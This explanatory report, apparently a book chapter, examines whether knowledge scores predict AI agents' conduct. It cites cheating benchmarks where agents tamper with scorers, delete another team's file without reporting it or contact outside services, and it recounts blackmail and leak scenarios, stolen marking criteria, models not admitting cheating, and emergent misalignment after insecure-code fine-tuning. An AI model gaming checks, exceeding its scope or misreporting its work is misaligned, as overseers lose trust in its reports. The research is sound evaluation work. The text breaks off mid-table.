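Models with similar knowledge scores can behave very differently. Three models in the expanded set had a composite score of about 0.8, but in the fictional scenarios o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Among all models with a composite score above 0.4, this rate ranged from 1% to 100%.

Much of this variation is between developers. Wang and colleagues took the seven developers with at least three models each, adjusted the models' safety ranks for knowledge, and measured how much the developers differed. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the developer accounts for all the variation), the result was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Both figures stayed above 0.25 whichever developer they left out.

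The relationship between knowledge and safety also differed by company. For blackmail and leaks, the correlation was +0.59 among OpenAI's eight models and +0.71 among Anthropic's five. Among Mistral's four models it was −1.00, meaning that the more knowledgeable a model was, the worse it behaved. But with only four models, two unrelated rankings will match or reverse each other perfectly one time in twelve.

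The audit cannot show whether some developers train their models to behave better. They may, but developers also differ in their training data, methods, model sizes and release dates, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences. MMLU and GPQA may also miss abilities that affect behaviour in the scenarios. To show that training caused the difference, researchers would have to change a model's training and keep everything else the same, as fine-tuning experiments do.

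A shop could still find the developer's name useful as a predictor, even without a causal explanation. The prediction would be rough because models from the same company differ and a company can change its methods between releases.

### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models on 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated.

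*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each model attempted every variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the program that scores its work, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

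| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences in cheating rates between the best models are small compared with the uncertainty. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, and both behaved well, although Fable cheated about five times as often as Astra. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same cheating rate as Fable, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true gap between Fable and Astra could be less than one percentage point.

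In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index of general capability, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 57, GPT-6.1 Sol at 55 and Gemini 4 Argon further back at 50. Gray Swan's rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, two to five times the rate for Opus 5.5. Among the Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

Other tests of leading models also found differences. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four developers tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby files. One of the Claude models took none of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares the cost to an attacker of breaking four leading models' safeguards under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude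 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under 300 dollars each.

### Whether more capable models cheat less

The overall pattern in Gray Swan's results could support using capability scores to predict which models cheat less. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead the capability rankings, made the seven models that cheated least. Newer models also cheated less than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that picked the model with the highest capability score would probably have avoided the models that cheated most on this test.

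The pattern has two possible explanations. Capability might reduce cheating, because an agent that can do a task properly has less need for a shortcut. Or the developers of the most capable models might also train harder against cheating, in which case the capability score only indicates who made the model.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, studied cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models in tests of their hacking skills. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. Another language model checked the logs for cheating and probably missed some cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

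According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The rate did not fall steadily across the three OpenAI versions, although differences of one or two points could be chance. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including training meant to make it behave well, and not on capability alone. The models did not always admit to cheating when the researchers asked.

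One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a mistake in its setup. The model kept looking for a solution, and wrote and ran code that contacted an internet service outside AISI's systems. When there is no proper way to finish a task, even a more capable agent can't finish it without a shortcut, and it may be better at finding one. An agent handling refunds would face the same problem if a customer had a good case but the payment system was down.

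Capable models can also cheat very often on a particular test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode, sometimes using elaborate methods to steal the marking criteria from the testing software. This single result does not show that weaker models would have cheated less.

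Even a strong overall correlation between capability and honest work would be of limited help in choosing between two leading models, because of range restriction. Models also rank differently on different kinds of conduct. As Faisal notes, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions, but they cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. A refund agent reads messages from strangers all day, so the shop might reasonably give resistance to hidden instructions more weight than the cheating rate.

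## What fine-tuning experiments show about scores and behaviour

Fine-tuning experiments can show whether training causes differences in conduct, which comparisons between developers cannot. Researchers take one model, train it further on a small set of examples, and run the same tests before and after. The model's size, original training data and developer stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in the results.

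Fine-tuning can disturb a model whatever the examples contain, so careful experiments also train a second copy in the same way on harmless examples. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the original model's result on a test of behaviour, *B<sub>c</sub>* the result of the harmless copy, and *B<sub>h</sub>* the result of the copy trained on harmful examples. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$B_h - B_0 = (B_c - B_0) + (B_h - B_c)$$

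The difference *B<sub>c</sub>* − *B*<sub>0</sub> is the effect of fine-tuning as such, and *B<sub>h</sub>* − *B<sub>c</sub>* is the effect of what the examples contained.

In fine-tuning experiments, behaviour has changed while test scores stayed the same, scores have changed while behaviour stayed the same, and both have changed for separate reasons. A model's score therefore does not determine its behaviour. The experiments cannot show how often scores and behaviour diverge among commercially available models, where high scores and good behaviour could still tend to occur together.

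### Insecure code and its side effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyse an effect they first reported in 2025. They trained models on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws, and the models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some argued for enslaving humans, told users to electrocute themselves, or suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

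Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used MMLU to test whether such models also lost knowledge. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and a control copy of each on secure code. GPT-4o then rated the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher ratings for better-behaved answers.

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
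|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3's score fell 32.1 points after training on insecure code. The score of its control copy, trained on secure code, fell 11.0 points, so the insecure code itself accounts for the other 21.1. Training on secure code did not lower the two GPT models' scores, so their whole drop comes from the content of the insecure examples.

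Costa and Vicente used 228 MMLU questions, four from each of the 57 subjects, and asked each one ten times. None of the four models had a statistically detectable loss after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 points lower, but the intervals included zero, and Qwen3.5 scored higher.

### How large a loss 228 questions could miss

Asking a question ten times removes much of the randomness in a model's answers, but the sample still contains only 228 questions. Suppose fine-tuning changes the outcome on a share *f* of them, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. With *n* questions, the standard error of the change in score is roughly

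$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

The table gives the margin of error for 228 questions and the smallest true loss that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Questions whose outcome changes | 95% margin of error | Loss detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±2.9 points | 4 points |
| 10% | ±4.1 points | 6 points |
| 20% | ±5.8 points | 8 points |

The published results are consistent with this. If an interval centred on −2.3 is symmetrical and includes zero, it must extend to −4.6 or lower. A loss of four or five points is therefore possible for GPT-4o and Qwen3, which is more than the gap between many leading models. If 10% of outcomes changed, detecting a one-point loss would take about 7,800 questions, roughly half of MMLU.

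Still, a loss of that size would not adequately explain why models start recommending violence. The MMLU result supports the limited claim that behaviour became much worse without a large loss of knowledge.

Fine-tuning also made the two Qwen models less coherent, which their MMLU scores did not show. GPT-4o rated the coherence of answers to the open-ended questions, and Qwen3's rating fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code. Yet every fine-tuned model returned a valid letter on every MMLU question, which was all the prompt required. Such an incoherent model would be useless to a shop for writing to customers. The incoherence also makes the behaviour ratings for the Qwen models less certain. Only 140 of the 240 answers from the Qwen3.5 fine-tuned on insecure code received a usable rating. The fine-tuned GPT-4o provides clearer evidence, because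 its coherence stayed at 95.8 while its behaviour got much worse.

Costa and Vicente were mainly interested in how models play roles. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and repeated every question ten times. Answers ranged from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o never gave answers four or more points apart to the same question in the same role. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it did so for 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and question, compared with 2 after fine-tuning on secure code. Such inconsistent answers within one role are a worry for anyone who gives an agent a role, though the models in this experiment had no tasks to carry out or tools to use.

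### Forgetting or a change of disposition

Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that the 30-day refund period starts on the order date, when it actually starts on delivery, and the agent agrees. The agent may know the rule and be agreeing to please the customer, or it may have lost track of the rule. A judge who only compares the reply with the correct answer would record the same fault in both cases.

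The *capability confound* affects much of the research on emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning makes a model forget facts, its test results may show more flattery, invention or deception even though its disposition hasn't changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tries to separate lost knowledge from changed disposition. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions about the training topic. For example, a model trained on insecure code was given no questions about malware.

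They express each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

Here *r<sub>b</sub>* is how often the original model shows behaviour *b*, and *r<sub>b</sub>′* is how often the fine-tuned model does. If a model deceives in 50% of answers before training and 70% after, the change is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

Domingues and colleagues measured ability with 500 questions from ARC's Challenge Set, 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. The models trained on harmful data lost 1.36 points on average, and their bad behaviour rose by 0.233. Control copies gained 0.14 points, and their bad behaviour fell by 0.023.

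Forgetting could confound the results for four of the eight behaviours: hallucination, flattery, deception and discrimination. Together, these rose by 0.261 in the harmful group and fell by 0.023 in the controls. If forgetting were the cause, the models that lost the most ability should also have changed the most. The correlations are in that direction but weak, between −0.04 and −0.27. Domingues and colleagues conclude that forgetting explains only a small part of the change, though they do not rule it out. A model could also forget the facts needed for a particular behaviour test but keep its school science and arithmetic.

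The average loss of 1.36 points also combines very different results. The table gives the change in score for five of the datasets, averaged over the eight models.

| Training examples | ARC | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong mathematics | −0.3 | −22.6 | +0.7 |
| Bad medical advice | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Wrong financial advice | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
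| Wrong legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |

A developer who reran only ARC would have noticed something wrong after the legal training and nothing after the insecure code.

The drop of 22.6 points after training on wrong mathematics shows why the confound can also work in the opposite direction. A model that has learned to give wrong answers may still be able to work out the right ones, so its lower score would reflect a change in disposition that looks like forgetting. The same training raised deception by 0.31, so scores and behaviour both changed, but the score fell because the examples taught wrong arithmetic.

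The change in ability also didn't predict which models were vulnerable. Averaged over all 13 datasets, Qwen3-8B gained a point on the ability tests and its bad behaviour rose by 0.236, while Qwen3.8-27B gained a fifth of a point and its bad behaviour rose by 0.001. Across all eight models, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.26 between lost ability and worse behaviour, which could easily be due to chance. Ministral-3-14B had both the largest loss of ability, at 6.7 points, and the largest rise in bad behaviour, at 0.565, so forgetting may account for part of its result.

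The calm result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to the fine-tuning method, which reached less of that model's unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Two language models judged the answers, and they agreed only moderately with a human annotator.

A short test of conduct can miss misbehaviour as completely as a knowledge test can. The models trained on insecure code never misbehaved on the eight questions that most studies use, but on the longer benchmark their discrimination had risen by 0.18.

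### Harmless examples

A shop is more likely to train its agent on past conversations with customers than on insecure code, but training on those conversations can also weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm. As few as 100 harmless examples can be enough, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which notes that toxicity filters cannot catch such examples because they contain nothing toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting did the most damage, and a shop's standard replies could easily contain lists.

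*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares how much safety and other abilities decline after fine-tuning. The researchers gave two versions of Llama 3 extra safety training, after which neither complied with any of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned both on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. Afterwards, one version complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests and the other with 59.6%. Scores on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and on MUSE-News, which is based on news articles, fell far less than compliance rose. Accuracy and compliance aren't directly comparable, but a developer who tracked only the science score would have had little warning that the models had become less safe.

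*DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation. It examined models' internal signals as they read harmful requests, before and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate inside the model, but the tendency to comply increased. If that is right, the fine-tuned model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and would probably identify a harmful one in a multiple-choice question, even though it is more likely to comply with it.

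Safe behaviour can also survive further training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents used simulated tools on tasks whose instructions were incomplete or carried a hidden risk. A separate model rated each run for safety and helpfulness. All four models did badly on safety at first, even though their developers had already given them safety training. Training them to use tools safely improved their safety ratings dramatically, and 84% of that improvement remained after later training for helpfulness.

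The Llama experiment counted the harmful requests that a chat model agreed to, while the agent experiment counted avoidable accidents during ordinary work. The agents' safety training also resembled the work the researchers tested them on, which may have helped it last. Fine-tuning can make a model less safe but doesn't always, so a company that fine-tunes its own model has reason to test for that.

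### Training a model for a role

Companies often fine-tune a model for tone as well as for a task, and a warm tone is an obvious choice for customer service. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the effects of training for warmth. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote the model's reply in each pair to sound warmer while keeping its content, and fine-tuned five models on the result.

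The warm models' error rate on questions with checkable answers was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The rise was 8.6 points on MedQA, which covers medicine, and 4.9 on TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the gap grew to 11 points. The warm models were least reliable with users who said they were sad. A refund agent trained this way might be more likely to agree with an upset customer who is wrong about the deadline.

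MMLU scores barely moved in four of the five models, but the smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points. GSM8K scores also held up, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. So neither a knowledge test nor a standard safety test would have revealed the problem. MMLU scores did not even track accuracy on other factual questions once the models answered warmly.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general is unlikely to have caused the warm models' mistakes. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. In the worst case, the instruction raised Qwen-32B's error rate by 14 points when users stated false beliefs. An instruction doesn't change the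 model itself, so its published MMLU score would stay the same.

These models answered questions and did not use tools. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless agent tasks, which involved either browsing websites or acting by writing code. They measured ability by success at ordinary tasks of the same kind rather than by a knowledge test. The table gives results before and after training.

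| Model and work | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every agent got better at its job and completed more harmful tasks. Hahm and colleagues call this a trade-off between capability and safety, but the refusal rates in the last column suggest two different causes. Llama and Gemini refused much less often, so they had become more willing to attempt harmful tasks. GPT-4o mini refused nearly as often as before, and Qwen refused more often. Much of the extra harm from these two may come from greater competence, because they now succeed at harmful tasks they used to attempt and fail. A shop that sees only the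 rising success rate can't tell which change has happened to its agent.

The researchers restored some of the refusals without retraining. When they made the Llama agent begin every reply with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 22% to 10%. Openings chosen by an automatic search also raised refusals, and reduced success on ordinary tasks by an average of only 1.8%. Because these openings are part of the harness, two shops could run the same model, with the same MMLU score, and have agents that respond very differently to a harmful request.

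### Steering a model with its scores protected

Researchers can also change behaviour by altering a model's internal signals while it runs, which they call *activation steering*. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To find a direction for flattery, researchers take pairs of answers, one flattering and one not, and average the difference between their activations:

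$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *h<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the activations for the *i*-th pair. The researchers add *v* to the model's activations *x* at one layer. A positive *α* pushes the model towards flattery and a negative one pushes it away.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested how far steering can change a model's behaviour when the loss in test scores is capped. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in two directions on each of seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and willingness to accept correction, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on MMLU, ARC's Challenge Set and HellaSwag within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. The lower end of the confidence interval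 had to stay within that limit on all three tests. Raj then tested the chosen strength, unchanged, on new questions.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Behaviour and scores both held up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (77%) |

When the scores were allowed to drop by up to 3 points, Raj could therefore usually change a model's behaviour and leave all three scores nearly intact. The poor result with a 1-point limit may be partly due to sample size. The MMLU and HellaSwag checks used 1,500 questions each. If steering changed the outcome on 5% of those, with equal gains and losses, chance alone would put the lower end of the interval about a point below zero.

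Performance fell on some measures other than the three protected scores. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Raj's main measure of behaviour was itself a multiple-choice test, in which the model chose between two answers. When the steered models wrote freely, only flattery followed the expected order. On a scale from 0 to 4, it averaged 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards it or against it. Steering towards refusal produced slightly fewer refusals than no steering. Raj used only 24 prompts for each behaviour and a single language model as judge. The results suggest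 that writing multiple-choice questions about conduct would not solve the shop's problem, because a model's choice between two printed answers can change without a matching change in its free replies.

### Higher scores without better behaviour

Training can also raise a score directly. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) describes models trained on the practice questions that come with ARC and HellaSwag, using wrong answers as well as right ones. Mistral-7B rose from 60% to 81% on ARC's Challenge Set and from 83% to 96% on HellaSwag. With right answers alone, it reached only 66% and 85%. Some of the HellaSwag gain may come from the model getting better at recognising the test's machine-written endings. Nothing in this training concerns refunds, tools or honesty, so a buyer would have no evidence that the 21-point gain on ARC meant a better agent. But the experiment measured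 only accuracy on tests, so it doesn't show whether the models' behaviour stayed the same.

Developers can get a milder version of the same effect without using a test's own questions, by training a model on similar exam material. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that newer models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K even when both were trained with the same computing power. Most of this advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same test-like material. Unlike contamination, practising the format need not expose a model to any of the answers. As with contamination, though, part of the gap between two models' scores may reflect how much each has practised.

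Training a model to imitate a stronger one can improve its style without adding much to its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models compared well with ChatGPT, but the models improved little or not at all on tests of knowledge that the copied answers did not cover. A business that judged an agent by a few pleasant conversations could therefore overestimate its knowledge, while one that relied on MMLU could overestimate how well it would behave.

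A single adjustment to a model can change both its benchmark scores and its behaviour. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) isolated what fine-tuning had added to each layer of a model and strengthened or weakened it. This improved results on some MMLU subjects by up to 5%. Strengthening the addition by 25% in Llama 2 13B increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Knowledge of the MMLU subjects is presumably unrelated to religious belief, but both respond to the adjustment because the same fine-tuning had affected both. A correlation between them across different strengths would therefore not show that either one causes the other.

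### Reading an unchanged score

If a shop fine-tunes a model and its MMLU score stays the same, the shop can conclude that the model has kept most of the knowledge that MMLU covers, within the margin of error. Forgetting is then a less likely explanation if the agent starts to misbehave, which is why Costa and Vicente ran the test. An unchanged score doesn't show that the model is still as good at mathematics, coherent writing or answering upset customers accurately. Each of these got worse in one of these experiments while MMLU held roughly steady.

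To find out whether fine-tuning changed the agent's conduct, the shop has to test the version it will run, with the shop's own instructions and harness, and compare it with the version from before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised the share of conversations in which the agent breaks a rule from 2% to 5%, the shop would need nearly 600 test conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

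## Studies of models working in particular roles with real people

A refund agent can know the shop's rules and still fail if, for example, the customer leaves out the delivery date, or misreads a correct reply and posts the kettle to the wrong address. Multiple-choice tests don't involve customers, and agent tests such as τ-bench simulate them with a language model. Some researchers have studied models with real people instead, and the most detailed comparison with exam scores comes from medicine.

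### Medical advice with and without the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. (The University of Oxford announced it as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

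Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose an action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

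| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. About 43% of responses gave the right action, and having a model made no significant difference.

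Part of the loss happened during the conversations. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

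The rest of the loss occurred when participants interpreted the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants were right about 39% of the conditions they finally listed, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, divide the drop of about 61 points slightly differently. They attribute 12 points to how patients word their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth of conversation and 30 to what patients do with the answer. By either count, about half the drop depends on the patient's decision, which no test of the model alone can measure. A refund agent depends less on what the customer does with its answer, because it can issue the refund itself. But it still needs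 the customer to give the right order number, and to follow its instructions if the kettle has to be returned.

Expertise may not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### What the exam questions predicted

Bean and colleagues also compared the participants' results with the three models' scores on 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The questions came from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's MedQA score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In 26 of the 30, it was also higher than the share who chose the right action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while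 its users scored below 20%.

A model's exam score on questions about a scenario's conditions was also largely uncorrelated with how well its users did on that scenario.

This comparison is between medical topics, though, and a buyer wants to compare models. Three models are too few to show whether the model with the highest MedQA score makes the best assistant. Each scenario also had only about 24 questions on average, unless some questions counted for several scenarios. A score of 80% on 24 questions has a margin of error of about 16 points, and that much noise would weaken the scores' correlation with any other measure.

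The three models may rank differently when tested alone than when people use them. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions on its own, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions, between 0.34 and 0.43 per response, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for users of GPT-4o. Chance could explain most of these differences.

The researchers then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, much as many agent tests use language models to play customers. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%. Their choices also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

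The simulations predicted little about which scenarios real people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients were 10 points more accurate at choosing an action, real participants were only about 2 or 3 points more accurate. For naming conditions, simulated and real accuracy were unrelated. τ-bench and τ²-bench simulate their customers too, so a shop should be cautious even about them, although they resemble its work much more closely than MMLU does.

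The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might panic or describe them more carefully. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they are unsure whether real users would benefit.

### Exams and clinical work

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, reached a more favourable result with many more models. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models on clinical tasks from 168 published studies, then compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA had the strongest rank correlation with clinical performance, at 0.59. The medical benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.79 on average.

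This 0.59 is consistent with the Oxford trial because most of the evaluations did not involve patients. In 66% of them, the clinical task was a set of multiple-choice questions, and 39% used quizzes or board exams. Scores on one exam should predict scores on another fairly well. MedQA scores predicted performance well on treatment, diagnosis and medical knowledge, but significantly less well on communicating with patients, managing their care as a whole and extracting information from records.

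Kim and Yoon estimated 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because nobody had published them. The typical study compared only three or four models, and more than half of the evaluations tested GPT models.

Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, correlated with clinical performance at about 0.54, almost as strongly as MedQA scores did. This is probably because generally stronger models are better at both, rather than because skill at school mathematics improves diagnosis.

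Medicine offers a better way to check whether an exam predicts performance in practice, because hospitals record what happens to patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching each MedQA case with the records of similar patients, having the model diagnose both, and testing whether its accuracy on the exam cases predicts its accuracy on the patients. Researchers could also compare how often a condition appears in the exam with how often a hospital sees it, because a test could predict well for common exam topics and still miss much of what a particular hospital treats.

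Alaa and colleagues tested popular benchmarks as a proof of concept and report significant gaps in validity. They point out that decades of research support licensing exams, including studies that relate doctors' scores to their later careers. That research is about people and gives no reason to assume that the exams work the same way for a language model. Yet they found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used public benchmarks based on exams.

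Testing a model on past hospital records would show how it handles real cases rather than exam cases, but not how patients would have responded to its advice. A shop could use this method more easily than a hospital. The shop could test models on last year's refund requests, whose correct outcomes it already knows, and check whether those with higher MMLU scores resolve more of them correctly.

### Solving problems and teaching

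*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's ability to solve mathematics problems separately from its ability to teach. A tutor needs both, because telling a pupil the answer is usually poor teaching. The teaching tasks test whether the model can find a pupil's mistake or write a helpful reply. A separate model, trained to distinguish expert teachers' responses from those of novices, scores the replies.

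Models that were good at solving problems were not necessarily good at teaching. The two abilities appeared to trade off, depending on how far a developer had specialised the model for tutoring. Teaching also became harder in longer conversations, where simple questioning strategies stopped working.

The benchmark measures the quality of replies rather than how much pupils learn from them, so it is weaker evidence than the Oxford trial about outcomes with real people. It does suggest that a role can require nearly the opposite of what an exam rewards. A model gets credit on an exam for answering at once, but a good tutor often holds the answer back. Similarly, a refund agent that immediately grants a request may be skipping the identity check.

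### Coding agents and the people who use them

Software developers have used agents for longer than people in most other professions, so researchers can study them at work. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied more than 15,000 people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own projects. Each time the agent stopped, the user could rate it from one to five stars. Users rated about 5% of the 36,000 sessions, and the average rating was 4.07.

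The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 in one experiment and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 in another, keeping the rest of the agent the same. Users were about 6% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. By comparison, showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3%.

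Chen and colleagues then checked whether benchmarks would have predicted these preferences. They used seven benchmarks, each matched to one type of work users did. All seven are agent benchmarks, like those *PACE* and *APTBench* tried to predict, and none is a multiple-choice test such as MMLU.

| Type of work | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: ratings | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
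|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
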